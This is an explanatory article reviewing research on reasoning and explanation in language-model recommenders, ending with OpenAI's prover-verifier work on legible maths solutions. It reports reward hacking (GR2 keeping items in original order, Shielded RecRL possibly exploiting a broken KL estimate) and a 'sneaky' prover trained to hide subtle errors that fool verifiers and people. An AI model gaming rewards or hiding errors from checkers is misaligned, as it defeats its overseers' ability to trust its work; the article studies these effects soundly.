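After reinforcement learning alone on all four kinds of item at once, the model still did 12% worse on ads with thinking on. According to the report's introduction, thinking consistently improves results when reinforcement learning covers only one kind of item, but in the report's own product results, thinking lowered scores at every list length. Selection seems to matter more, although it also favors the thinking mode because all the examples in that last stage include reasoning, so the model gets no further practice at answering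 directly. The highest product score in the comparison, 4.34%, came from a different final stage with thinking off.

The OneReason results also complicate the idea of linguistic inertia. The team split each passage of reasoning into segments and measured the probability of the correct item after each one. In thinking mode, that probability mostly rose as the text grew longer, even for the imitation model, whereas it should have fallen with each segment if length were the whole problem. But even after the full passage, the correct item was less probable than with thinking off. Some of the loss therefore seems to come from switching to thinking mode, where the model has had little practice choosing items without reasoning, and the reasoning text recovers only part of that loss.

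At Meta, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a narrower task. In *Generative Reasoning Re-ranker*, they trained a model called GR2 to reorder ten items that another recommender had picked. They compared two ways of getting reasoning from a larger teacher model. The first gives the teacher the correct item and asks it to justify the choice, which they warn can produce an argument that doesn't reflect the teacher's own reasoning. The second withholds the correct item and keeps asking until the teacher picks it. This prevents the teacher from working backward from the answer, but a random guess would be right one time in ten on each try, so some bad reasoning will get through.

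GR2 beat OneRec-Think by 2.4% in Recall@5, but both models reason, so the comparison doesn't measure how much reasoning adds. Liang and colleagues report that better reasoning examples brought substantial gains in their ablations. They also found that during reinforcement learning the model learned to collect rewards by leaving the ten items in their original order, and they had to redesign the reward to prevent this.

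The successes and failures therefore differ mainly in how the developers chose the reasoning. Recommendations got worse when the reasoning merely sounded plausible, whether the model picked up that habit from other tasks or learned it from a teacher, and improved a little when the reasoning was selected because it led to the right item. Sensible reasoning can lead to the wrong item because, as the OneRec Team points out, many items are plausible and the user's intention is never visible. In maths, by contrast, a sound argument usually leads to the one correct answer.

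### What reasoning examples do to the weights

All these losses occur when the model reasons before choosing an item. The OneReason report has two comparisons relevant to whether training on reasoning makes the model worse at recommending without reasoning first.

The first comparison suggests that learning to reason may make recommendations slightly worse. The OneRec Team fine-tuned another copy of OneReason's starting checkpoint only on recommendations and item descriptions. This copy scored slightly higher than OneReason did with thinking off after the imitation stage: 3.00% against 2.96% on products, 6.55% against 6.49% on ads, and 16.70% against 15.52% on live streams. But OneReason had also trained on about 1.5 million general examples and several other tasks, so the difference may have nothing to do with reasoning.

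The second comparison has better controls and gives the opposite result. The team continued training one copy of a model on 100,000 examples without reasoning, and another on 50,000 without reasoning and 40,000 with it. The two sets had the same number of tokens. Both models then recommended items with thinking turned off. The model that had seen reasoning had a higher Recall@64 on products (3.67% against 3.33%), live streams (17.69% against 15.59%) and videos (0.21% against 0.18%). On ads the two were almost equal, at 6.68% and 6.72%.

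A model can therefore benefit from reasoning examples in training even if it writes no reasoning when used. The small student models in the distillation experiments similarly gained from explanations placed after the answer. The best proportion of reasoning examples varied by item type and was low for ads. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, but a 13% gain on live streams is large enough to take seriously.

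### Reasoning without words

If written reasoning helps mainly by giving the model more computation before it answers, the words may be unnecessary. To test this, He and colleagues developed PauseRec, which inserts several copies of a new, meaningless token between the history and the item. The model processes these pauses like any other tokens, which gives it extra steps to combine information.

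The researchers initialize the pause token's embedding to the average of all token embeddings, which places it between words and items, and first train only this embedding on item descriptions. They then train the whole model to predict the next item, computing the loss only on the item's tokens. The model therefore doesn't have to imitate a teacher's prose, and a long explanation can't outweigh the item in the loss.

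On three Amazon datasets, PauseRec scored up to 6.22% higher than ordinary next-item training and models that reason in words. It also cut training time by up to 65% and the time to produce a recommendation by up to 71.3%. *OneLatent* (2026) takes a similar approach, citing overthinking and the brittleness of written reasoning. It trains one model to recommend either directly or after hidden reasoning steps.

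For a developer who only wants better recommendations, pauses seem better than written reasoning. But pauses give customers no explanation to read, so a shop that wants to offer one still has to train a model to write it.

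## Recommenders whose explanations are trained to improve accuracy

Some developers use a recommender's accuracy as the training signal for its explanations. RecPIE, the most thoroughly tested system described here, predicts ratings with about 3% less error than the same recommender without explanations. This is good evidence that adding explanations need not make recommendations worse, but weaker evidence that explaining itself improved them, because their text also gives the recommender information it would otherwise lack.

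### When the rating and the explanation disagree

Many explainable recommenders predict a star rating and write a sentence to go with it. A shared network turns the user and the item into a list of numbers, then one output layer turns those numbers into a rating and another turns them into text. The target texts are sentences from customers' reviews, so, like LUMEN's narratives, they are not tied to how the model arrived at its output.

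The rating and the explanation don't depend on each other, so they can disagree. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Coherency Improved Explainable Recommendation via Large Language Model*, give the example of a hotel guest who left one star and complained about a small, shallow pool. One earlier model predicted three stars but wrote only praise for a comfortable bed and room.

Their own model, CIER, predicts the rating first and bases the explanation on it. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with LoRA to assign a probability to each of the digits 1 to 5. The predicted rating is the average of the digits weighted by those probabilities, so 60% on 5, 30% on 4 and 10% on 3 gives 4.5. CIER then averages the digits' embeddings with the same weights and feeds the result back in as a single vector, which preserves the model's uncertainty about the rating. It generates the explanation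 from that vector, the user and the item.

Liu and colleagues tested whether access to the rating helps by hiding it from the model while it wrote the explanation. On Amazon film reviews, GPT-4o judged that the rating and explanation agreed in 89.8% of 500 cases when the model could use the rating, and in 81.8% when it could not. On Yelp restaurant and TripAdvisor hotel reviews, agreement was between three and four percentage points higher with the rating, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

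The effect on rating accuracy is much less clear. The usual measure is root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which penalises large errors heavily. CIER's RMSE was 1.009 stars on Yelp, compared with 1.013 for the best earlier models that also generate explanations, and 0.951 on Amazon, compared with 0.952. On TripAdvisor it was 0.797, slightly worse than the 0.791 of NRT, a far smaller model from 2017.

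These comparisons don't show whether explaining affected the ratings, because they don't include a version of CIER trained on ratings alone. That control would have been informative, since the researchers gave the explanation loss ten times the weight of the rating loss. CIER has 7 billion parameters but only matches much smaller models. Training it to explain may have reduced its accuracy, or user and item IDs may give a language model little useful information.

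### RecPIE's training loop

*Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) reverses CIER's order and trains the explanations to make the ratings more accurate. In its system, RecPIE, a language model writes the explanations and a small neural network predicts the ratings.

The language model (Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters) receives a user's past visits on Google Maps and a candidate place, and writes one reason the user might like the place and one reason they might not. DistilBERT, a small text encoder, turns each reason into a vector. The recommender combines these two vectors with three others, for the user, the place and the sequence of past visits, to predict the user's rating.

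Training alternates between the two models. In the first half of each cycle, the recommender stays fixed while the language model writes reasons for visits whose ratings are known. Each pair of reasons earns a reward based on the prediction that follows:

R = 1 / (1 + |ŷ − y|)

Here ŷ is the predicted rating and y is the real one. An exact prediction gets a reward of 1, an error of 0.25 gets 0.8, and an error of 1 gets 0.5. Proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method, then adjusts the language model's LoRA weights to make high-reward texts more probable, while limiting how much each update can change the model. In the second half of each cycle, the language model stays fixed and the recommender trains on the new texts to reduce its squared error. The cycle repeats until both models stop improving.

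Wang and colleagues describe the reward as measuring how much an explanation improves the prediction, but the formula measures only how accurate the prediction is. The reward is therefore high for a place that nearly everyone likes, regardless of the explanation. This makes the training signal noisier, though it still favors useful explanations on average.

The design removes two of the main ways that explaining could lower accuracy. The recommender and the language model share only the user's vector, which goes at the start of the language model's prompt. Learning to write explanations therefore can't overwrite most of the recommender's weights. The recommender can also learn to ignore text that doesn't help.

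### Accuracy with and without the explanations

The main dataset has about 7.5 million ratings by 47,377 users, drawn from Google Maps data for Mountain View, California. The researchers held back a fifth of the ratings for testing. RecPIE's RMSE was 0.2976, 3.3% lower than the best of 21 other systems. An error this small is probably not measured in stars. If they rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the improvement is about 0.04 of a star.

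RecPIE differs from the other systems in many ways, so its own ablations are more useful than comparisons with them. The most important ablation replaces the two text vectors with trainable vectors of the same size. The resulting recommender has the same capacity but no text, so it is the baseline in the table.

| What the recommender gets | RMSE | Change from no text |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable numbers, no text | 0.3075 | – |
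| Both reasons, language model not trained on the reward | 0.3098 | +0.7% |
| One explanation, for or against | 0.3088 | +0.4% |
| A list of the place's relevant properties | 0.3044 | −1.0% |
| Only the reason to like the place | 0.3011 | −2.1% |
| Summaries of the user's tastes | 0.3008 | −2.2% |
| Both reasons, full RecPIE | 0.2976 | −3.2% |

The researchers ran each method ten times, and results typically varied by 0.001 to 0.0015 between runs. Differences of more than about 0.001 between the averages are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in training. The test set has about 1.5 million ratings, so the choice of test cases has little effect on the results.

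The baseline also has the extra capacity, so that doesn't explain the gain. The reward seems to be essential, because without it the explanations made predictions slightly worse than no text at all. Teacher-written reasoning had a similar effect in the recommenders that choose an item after thinking. The researchers also report that rewarding common measures of explanation quality instead of accuracy made the recommendations less accurate.

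The result for a single explanation matters because it is closest to what a shop would show its customers. There, the language model first decides whether the user would like the place and then justifies its decision. But Llama 3.1 is bad at predicting ratings by itself, with an RMSE of 0.3477 when only prompted, and its explanation probably passes its mistakes on to the recommender. If the model writes a reason for each side instead, it doesn't have to decide, and the recommender can weigh the two reasons.

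Summaries of the user's tastes gave about two thirds of the full gain, although the prompt for them doesn't include the candidate place. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on explaining a particular recommendation. Only the remaining third supports the conclusion Wang and colleagues draw from this result, that reasoning matters more than summarizing.

Two other results suggest that the text helps most when data is scarce. RecPIE trained on a quarter of the data had an RMSE of 0.3037, lower than that of the no-text version trained on all of it. Its advantage over the best competing system was larger for users with unusual tastes. The second result is weaker evidence, because the researchers measured the absolute reduction in error, and there is more error to remove when a user is hard to predict.

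### World knowledge as an alternative explanation

The recommender represents each place only by an ID and a learned vector of eight numbers. It receives no name, category or description, whereas the language model does. In one printed example, the text identifies Kappo Nami Nami as a Japanese restaurant and Oren's Hummus as an Israeli-Mediterranean one. Explanations may help largely because they give the recommender facts like these, which it could not otherwise get.

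Wang and colleagues tested this by adding profiles of the places, also written by a language model. RMSE barely changed, from 0.2976 to 0.2971, and they concluded that outside knowledge plays a limited role. But this shows only that more facts don't help when the recommender already has the explanations. To measure how much the facts in the explanations contribute, researchers would have to give the no-text recommender a vector made from each place's name and description. The list of relevant properties comes closest to that control, and it produced about a third of the gain.

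Of the language models they tried, newer ones did better, and the order matched their ranking on a test of logical reasoning. But newer models usually also know more about the world, so the ranking doesn't show whether reasoning or knowledge caused the improvement. GPT-2 achieved about 30% of the full gain, with an RMSE of 0.3045. Its training data predates the 2021 reviews, so its gain can't come from having memorized them. GPT-2 is also very poor at reasoning, so its gain probably comes from simple associations between words.

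Memorization of Mountain View in particular probably doesn't explain the rest. The researchers repeated the experiment in Wyoming, which is presumably less familiar to a language model, and found larger relative improvements over the other systems. They also report improvements on hotels, restaurants and films.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Wang and colleagues argue that the trade-off between explanation and accuracy is not inherent, because explanations can be trained to serve both. RecPIE is a counterexample to the claim that explaining always reduces accuracy, at least when compared with a no-text version of the same recommender. Some of the gain may disappear if a shop already gives its recommender good product descriptions, so the shop would have to measure again whether the explanations still help.

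The claim is less convincing when explainability means using decision rules that people can follow. As evidence of the usual trade-off, Wang and colleagues cite a field experiment in which restricting a firm to such rules reduced its profits by 7.5%. RecPIE is not restricted in this way, and its predictions still come from a neural network that is hard to inspect. That network now also takes text as part of its input.

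The gain also required training runs of about 20 hours each on four high-end processors. The researchers propose writing the explanations in advance to avoid delays, but 47,377 users and 133,599 places make about 6.3 billion pairs, each needing two texts. In practice, another recommender would first have to produce a short list of places.

### Useful explanations can still be false

The reward depends only on the rating, so a false explanation gets the same reward as a true one if both lead to the same prediction. In one printed example, a user gave McDonald's five stars, and RecPIE's explanation of why the user might like it refers to "fast-food restaurants like Walmart". In another, RecPIE suggests that a user might like Walmart because the names "America's Tire" and "Walmart" are similar. Such explanations can still help the recommender, which receives each one as eight numbers. Those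 numbers might reflect the general tone or the kind of place as much as the stated reason.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a useful explanation may not faithfully describe how the model made its decision. They report tests in which the explanations contained information relevant to the model's predictions and matched reasons that consumers gave. This is some evidence that the explanations aren't arbitrary, but an explanation can contain relevant information without giving the correct reason for a prediction. Every prediction also depends on the user's vector, the place's vector and the visit history, and the explanations don't describe what these contributed.

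The researchers also use attention as a sign of which explanation mattered. Across the dataset, the two explanations together received about 39% of the recommender's attention, and the positive one received more when users rated the place highly. In the main worked example, the positive explanation has an attention value of 0.92 and the negative one 0.11. These add up to 1.03, but by the researchers' own definition the shares for all five inputs should add up to 1, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong or measure something else.

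In one study, 566 participants chose RecPIE's explanations as the most informative of five options 61.5% of the time. But they were imagining that they had visited a list of places, so they could judge only whether an explanation sounded plausible for that history.

### RGCF-XRec and SK Telecom's recommender

Papers on two other systems report ablations that remove the explanatory text. *Reasoning-guided Collaborative Filtering with Language Models for Explainable Recommendation* (Anwaar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest gain from including it. In the paper's system, RGCF-XRec, a language model writes reasoning about a user and an item, and a scoring rule discards weak passages. The system turns the rest into vectors for a second language model, which names the next purchase and explains it. With the reasoning, the first recommendation was correct 52.6% of the time on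 toys and 55.7% on sports goods, compared with 38.3% and 40.4% without it.

There are strong reasons to doubt that the reasoning caused this difference. The first language model gets the correct label when it writes the reasoning, and a quarter of each passage's quality score depends on how well it supports that label. The researchers then drop records whose reasoning fails the filter, which leaves about 66% of the passages for toys and 56% for sports goods. If the researchers prepared the test data the same way, the full system had easier cases and hints about the answer.

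When Anwaar and colleagues kept all the reasoning, accuracy was 44.2% on toys and 42.8% on sports goods. This shrinks the gain on sports goods from 15 points to about two, and the hints could account for those two. The scores without reasoning also match those of an earlier system, A-LLMRec, to four decimal places on all five ranking measures. Removing the reasoning may turn RGCF-XRec into A-LLMRec, but the researchers don't say so. They may have copied the figures instead of running the ablation.

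The recommender from the Korean company SK Telecom is a more useful comparison. In *Think Wise, Collaborate Effectively*, Park, Kim and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to write a rationale and then choose an item from a list of candidates. They had GPT-4o models write rationales for known purchases and discard the unconvincing ones. They fine-tuned Gemma on the remaining rationales, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing the correct item, with partial credit for wrong items that a conventional recommender scored as likely. As in RecPIE, the reward depends on the recommendation and not on the quality of the rationale, apart from its formatting.

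Park and colleagues compared the full system with the same trained model told to output only the item, and with a model trained and used without rationales. The full system did best in all eight Amazon product categories. This suggests that writing the rationale helped at run time, although the comparison favors the full system because the model always answered with a rationale during reinforcement learning. They also conclude that rationales help during training, because the model trained with rationales did better than the one trained without them, even when both output only the item. They present the results in a bar chart without numerical values, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

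The second comparison is more relevant to a developer worried about damage to the weights, and it points to a benefit, as the best-controlled OneReason experiment did. But Park and colleagues removed the rationale examples from fine-tuning without replacing them with item-only versions, so the model without rationales had less practice at predicting purchases. That alone could have made it worse.

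## Explaining a recommender without changing it

A developer who can't accept any loss in ranking quality can freeze the recommender and train a second model to explain its choices. The rankings then stay the same however bad the explanations are. But the second model did not make the choices, so its explanations may sound plausible and still be wrong. Two papers on such systems, Shielded RecRL and LLMXRec, did not test for this. A third, RecExplainer, did so only in part.

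### Shielded RecRL

*Shielded RecRL* (Tiwari and Chauhan, 2026) applies this design to fantasy and romance books on Amazon. Its recommender uses matrix factorization, which represents each user and each book by a list of 128 numbers. To score a book for a user, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Tiwari and Chauhan trained the recommender on data from 2,847 users and 8,923 books, then froze it. They call this ordinary freezing "gradient shielding".

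The explainer is TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. Tiwari and Chauhan trained it with LoRA, which added about 4.5 million trainable parameters, or 0.4% of the model. The prompt lists books the user has enjoyed, the user's favorite genres, and the title, author, genres and description of the recommended book. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to earn a high reward, which is

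R = 0.5 · min(words / 40, 1) + 0.3 · (share of relevant keywords used) + 0.2 · (complete sentences and proper punctuation)

A well-punctuated 40-word text with no relevant keywords gets a reward of 0.7, higher than the trained model's average of 0.62. The reward does not depend on whether the explanation is true or matches the recommender's reasons. Tiwari and Chauhan read 500 explanations and found invented details in 8% and generic descriptions in 12%.

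### Results that the design already guarantees

| Explanations | Relative click-through rate (simulated) | Average reward | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | – | 0.230 |
| Fixed template | 1.089 | 0.31 | 0.230 |
| TinyLlama before training | 1.156 | 0.43 | 0.230 |
| TinyLlama after training | 1.225 | 0.62 | 0.231 |

Tiwari and Chauhan present the last column as confirmation that their method preserves ranking quality. But a frozen recommender always gives the same ranking for the same input, so its NDCG@10 should not change. Tiwari and Chauhan don't explain the rise of 0.001. They may have tested the two versions on different samples of users, or one of the figures may be a mistake. They also planned to report the correlation between the rankings before and after training, but the results don't include it. It should be 1, and any lower value would reveal a fault in the setup.

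They call the preservation of quality "significant" and cite a p-value of 0.89 for the difference in NDCG@10, but that p-value shows only that the test detected no difference. The test was unnecessary because they could have checked directly whether the two sets of rankings were identical.

The 22.5% rise in click-through rate involved no real clicks. A program calculated the probability of a click as

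σ(s + 0.3a)

where s is the recommender's score for the book, a is a computed score for the explanation's appeal, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The recommender's score is the same with or without an explanation, so a more appealing explanation raises the click-through rate by construction. For example, if s is 0, the probability is 50% without an explanation and 57% with one whose appeal is 1, a relative rise of 15%. The reported confidence interval, from 19.8% to 25.3%, covers variation within the simulation and not uncertainty about how real customers would respond. Even in the simulation, TinyLlama produced more than two thirds of the rise before any training.

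The reported KL divergences are also impossible, because a true KL divergence is never negative. Tiwari and Chauhan used a KL penalty to keep the explainer close to the original TinyLlama, and they report divergences of −32.78 at the best checkpoint and between −61.84 and −86.29 in their ablations. Training software usually estimates the divergence from generated texts, by averaging the logarithm of how much more probable each text is under the trained model than under the original. That works if the texts are a fair sample of what the trained model would write, but Tiwari and Chauhan used top-k and top-p settings that allowed only the more probable tokens at each step. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, part of the documentation for the library they used, warns that top-k sampling can make the estimate negative and recommends turning both settings off.

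This error may have distorted the training. Training subtracts 0.05 times the estimated divergence from the reward, so an estimate of −32.78 adds about 1.6, more than the best possible explanation could earn. The model may have learned to exploit the faulty estimate instead of writing better explanations. The paper also cites its KL results as evidence that the rankings barely changed, but those results describe only the explainer.

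The rankings stay the same, however good or bad the explanations are, because no training update reaches the recommender. This holds only while the recommender stays frozen. If explanations persuade customers to buy different things and the developer later retrains the recommender on those purchases, its rankings can change.

### Reasons the recommender never used

In one published example, Shielded RecRL recommends *The Name of the Wind* to a reader who loved the *Mistborn* series and cites the book's "rich magical elements". The recommender learned only from which users chose which books and never received a description or genre, though magic may well be why the same people enjoy both.

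The explainer never receives the recommender's scores or the numbers behind them. If a different recommender had picked the same book for the same reader, the explainer would have received the same prompt and could have written the same explanation.

LLMXRec, an earlier system, has the same limitation. *Unlocking the Potential of Large Language Models for Explainable Recommendations* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes a LLaMA language model on 240 examples and uses it to explain the top choice of three conventional recommenders. The researchers prompted it for reasons why the customer "needs to watch this movie", which is closer to requesting a sales pitch than an account of the ranking. They argue that the explainer can't lower the recommender's accuracy because the two are separate. Unlike Tiwari and Chauhan, they don't test this experimentally, but the separation makes a test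 unnecessary.

Luo and colleagues evaluated the explanations in three ways. They trained another LLaMA model to pick the better of two explanations, and it chose LLMXRec's over those of other language models in 87% to more than 99% of comparisons. Five people rated explanations for how reasonable, attractive and redundant they were. The researchers also tested whether LLMXRec could infer facts missing from its prompt, such as a customer's age or the price of a game. They warn that older after-the-fact methods may misrepresent how a recommender makes its choices, but none of their tests checks whether LLMXRec does too.

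### Training the explainer to imitate the recommender

In *RecExplainer*, Lei, Lian and colleagues (2023) trained Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to reproduce the output of a frozen recommender. They reasoned that a language model that can predict a recommender's choices may also be able to explain them. The recommender was SASRec, which predicts a customer's next purchase from the sequence of earlier ones.

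Vicuna learned to name the item SASRec would rank first, to put five items in SASRec's order, and to predict whether SASRec would score an item high or low. The correct answers came from SASRec, not from what customers bought. The researchers included general conversations in the training data to limit catastrophic forgetting.

They built three versions. One gets the customer's purchases as a list of titles, another gets SASRec's embeddings of the customer and the items, and a hybrid gets both.

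The first test of agreement was whether the explainer could predict SASRec's output on held-out data. The hybrid version correctly predicted a high or low score 91.9% of the time for video games on Amazon, 81.1% for films and television, and 98.2% for games on Steam. Vicuna without this training was right about half the time, no better than guessing. The test was fairly easy because it left out items whose scores fell between SASRec's bottom 50% and top 20%.

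For the second test, the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict SASRec's score from the text of the explanation. For Amazon video games, the mean squared error was 1.28 with explanations from the hybrid version and 3.70 with explanations from the original Vicuna. The hybrid's text therefore contains information about SASRec's decision. But the hybrid's explanations printed in the paper start with "yes" or "no", and the paper doesn't mention removing those words before the test. BERT may have relied mostly on that verdict. If so, an explanation with the right verdict and the wrong reasons could still score well.

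Close agreement with the recommender does not guarantee good explanations. The version that gets only embeddings predicted high and low scores even better than the hybrid did on all three datasets, yet GPT-4 rated its explanations the lowest of any system tested. They averaged between 1.3 and 1.7 out of 3, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the hybrid and just over 2 for the original Vicuna. The main fault was invented purchases, such as a gaming keyboard that one customer had never bought.

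Models can also agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the input. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared 11 language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They deleted one sentence at a time and measured how far each deletion shifted a model's answer. The median squared correlation between pairs of models was 0.72 for their answers but 0.45 for their responses to the deletions. The gap narrowed when the researchers compared only questions with the same correct answer, so part of it came from the models getting the same questions right. None of the models was a recommender or had been trained to imitate another, so RecExplainer might do better. One could test it similarly by deleting a purchase that RecExplainer's explanation cites and checking whether SASRec's score falls.

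### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

Users can't be expected to notice when an explanation is wrong. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) used a film recommender that records how it reached each choice, such as from a film the user watched, through a shared genre, to the recommended film. A language model turned some of these records into short explanations. It wrote other explanations without seeing the record or the user's history, so it made up viewing habits or tastes. The 216 participants rated the made-up explanations 3.63 out of 5 on average and the factual ones 3.12.

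Length may account for some of that difference. The factual explanations were about one sentence long, and Wardatzky and colleagues found that longer explanations generally got higher ratings. Participants were also judging recommendations made for someone else, so false claims about viewing habits were harder for them to spot. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Shielded RecRL, which gives half of its reward for length.

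*From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference with a matrix-factorization recommender whose numbers people can interpret. The recommender predicts a user's rating as a weighted average of the ratings that five types of viewer would give. The researchers had a language model write some explanations from these types and weights, and others from films the user had liked. Participants rated the explanations based on liked films as slightly more transparent, although the recommender doesn't choose films by comparing them with ones the user liked. However, the researchers told the language model not to mention the weights in the explanations based on viewer types. Many participants found those explanations vague, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to a clear account of the recommender's calculation.

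A more reliable approach is to first find out what changes the recommender's choice, then base the explanation on that evidence. In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) left the recommender unchanged and searched each user's history for a set of films whose removal would push the top recommendation out of the top five. A language model then summarized what those films had in common, for instance that they were comedies and dramas from the 1990s.

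Much of that evidence is lost in the summary. Depending on the search method, the sets averaged between 10 and 21 films, too many for one sentence to describe well. Language models tuned for this job wrote summaries that fitted only about a third to a half of the films in the set. The summaries also fitted many films outside it, and the two rates differed by at most 22 percentage points. Explanations like these are still partly grounded in the recommender's behavior, unlike those from LLMXRec or Shielded RecRL.

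A separate explainer may have a further disadvantage if the recommender is itself a language model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested how well explanations help an observer predict a language model's answers to similar questions. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This disadvantage doesn't apply to a matrix-factorization recommender, which can't write its own explanations.

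### Running two models

Generating an explanation takes far more computation than making the recommendation, although Tiwari and Chauhan describe the extra computation as minimal. Scoring all 8,923 books for one user takes about 1.1 million multiplications. TinyLlama needs roughly a thousand times as many for each token it writes, so a 50-token explanation of one book takes about 50,000 times as much computation as ranking the whole catalogue. This is still practical with a model that small, especially if the shop explains only the items a customer opens. Larger explainers need much more computation. The 70-billion-parameter model that Manderlier and colleagues chose needed eight graphics processors.

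An explainer trained to imitate a recommender also needs updating whenever the recommender changes, or it will keep explaining the old one. Shielded RecRL avoids these updates only because its explanations don't depend on how the recommender works.

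## Language models trained to be checkable or to report on their answers

When a language model solves a maths problem, it usually works out its answer in the same text that a reader would check, so training that changes the text can also change the answer. Freezing a recommender avoids this problem because a second model can write the explanations. Researchers at OpenAI found that training a model to write easily checked solutions improved its accuracy only about half as much as training it for correct answers alone. A later system avoided almost all of that loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution, but its developers didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. OpenAI has also trained a model to answer and then report whether it followed its instructions, with a separate reward for the report.

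### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, call a solution legible if people or another trusted system can follow it well enough to spot any errors. A legible solution may not show how the model reasoned, because the model could have found the answer some other way. An accurate account of the model's reasoning can also be too complicated to check.

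Having people check every solution during training would be slow, so the researchers used a small language model instead. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and the small model, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. Both belong to the GPT-4 family and were lightly trained on written maths. Pretraining the prover took roughly 1,000 times as much computation as pretraining the verifier, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The problems were grade-school word problems with known answers, along with 100,000 similar ones made with ChatGPT. The researchers trained the prover on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half.

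Write z for a solution to problem x, and v(x, z) for the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. In the ideal case, two conditions hold:

Completeness: for every problem x, the prover's solution z is correct and v(x, z) = 1

Soundness: for every incorrect solution z, even one from a prover trained to deceive, v(x, z) = 0

No real pair of models can meet this standard, so the researchers trained models in rounds to get closer to it. In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones to the same problem. These solutions come from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds.

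The prover then trains by reinforcement learning against that verifier. It plays a helpful role half the time, when it is prompted to write a clear and correct solution, and a sneaky role the other half, when it is prompted to write one with a subtle flaw that leads to a wrong answer. In the next round, the verifier also trains on the new sneaky solutions, so tricks that used to fool it stop working. Both models restart from their original weights each round, and only the verifier's training data changes.

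In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. After one round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. After three rounds, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly, which gave 75. A reader can find this second mistake only by going back to the problem.

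To calculate the reward, the researchers take the verifier's score for each solution and subtract the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If s is the result, the reward in the helpful role is

R = s, if the solution is correct and s > 0

R = −s, if the solution is incorrect and s > 0

R = −1, if s ≤ 0

In the sneaky role, the first two rewards switch places.

### Accuracy and human checking

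For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the starting model, rewarding it only for correct final answers. They then gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether solutions from the different models were correct. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, and together they made 15,983 judgements.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the accuracy of the original models at 80% for the one trained only for correctness and 60% for the one trained to be checkable. OpenAI says that checkability training achieved half the improvement of training only for correctness, which would mean that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

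| Model | Accuracy on maths problems | People checking its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | About 40% (implied) | Standard for comparison |
| Trained only for correct answers | 80% | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Trained to be correct and checkable | 60% | About as accurate as with the starting model |

The model trained only for correct answers wrote longer and longer solutions. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its text became largely unintelligible, although its answers were still correct. People's accuracy fell most on problems the model could not solve reliably, where checking matters most.

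The time limit probably accounts for some of this. A solution that works through a problem three times takes longer to read, so people may have run out of time on solutions they could have followed with another minute. The study left out about a third of the problems because the model had solved them either every time or never in 128 attempts. The results therefore apply to problems of medium difficulty for these models.

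There is weaker evidence that the sneaky prover also got better at fooling people. In a pilot study, 10 people judged its solutions less accurately from round to round. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot had design flaws.

### What the legibility tax measures

Kirchner and colleagues call the gap between 80% and 60% a legibility tax, and credit the idea to Leike (2022). *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike's post, defines a performance tax as the ability a model loses through alignment, compared with an unaligned baseline. For the legibility tax, the baseline is the model trained only for correct answers, which serves the same purpose as the label-only baseline in classifier experiments.

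The checkable model scored about 20 points higher than the starting model, so checkability training improved its maths, though by less than the training that produced the 80% model. The researchers trained both models from the same starting point, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained the 80% model further to be checkable.

Leike also suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If matching the baseline requires a model to write two solutions and submit the better one, the tax is 100%. This measure would suit the checkable prover because it comes with a verifier that can choose among its solutions. Kirchner and colleagues tested how well the verifier chooses and found that it improved in later rounds. But they gave it sets in which exactly half the solutions were correct, so the results don't show how many attempts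 the checkable prover would need to reach 80%.

### Possible causes of the tax

The reward favors convincing solutions over correct ones. For example, the helpful prover gets a reward of −1 for a correct solution that scores just below the batch average, but a higher reward of −0.2 for an incorrect solution that scores 0.2 above average. The researchers chose this rule because it made training work, but a model trained with it will naturally be less accurate than one rewarded only for correct answers.

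The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first. Training went worse, because the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles that even a very small model could tell apart. A verifier can then score solutions well by recognizing the style, without learning to find mistakes. They did not have people check the solutions from this version.

Learning to deceive may have lowered accuracy too. The helpful and sneaky provers are one model with two prompts, so the same weights are trained to produce both right and wrong answers. The helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest that sharing weights may be why. If so, part of the overall loss in accuracy comes from this way of training a verifier, not from making answers legible.

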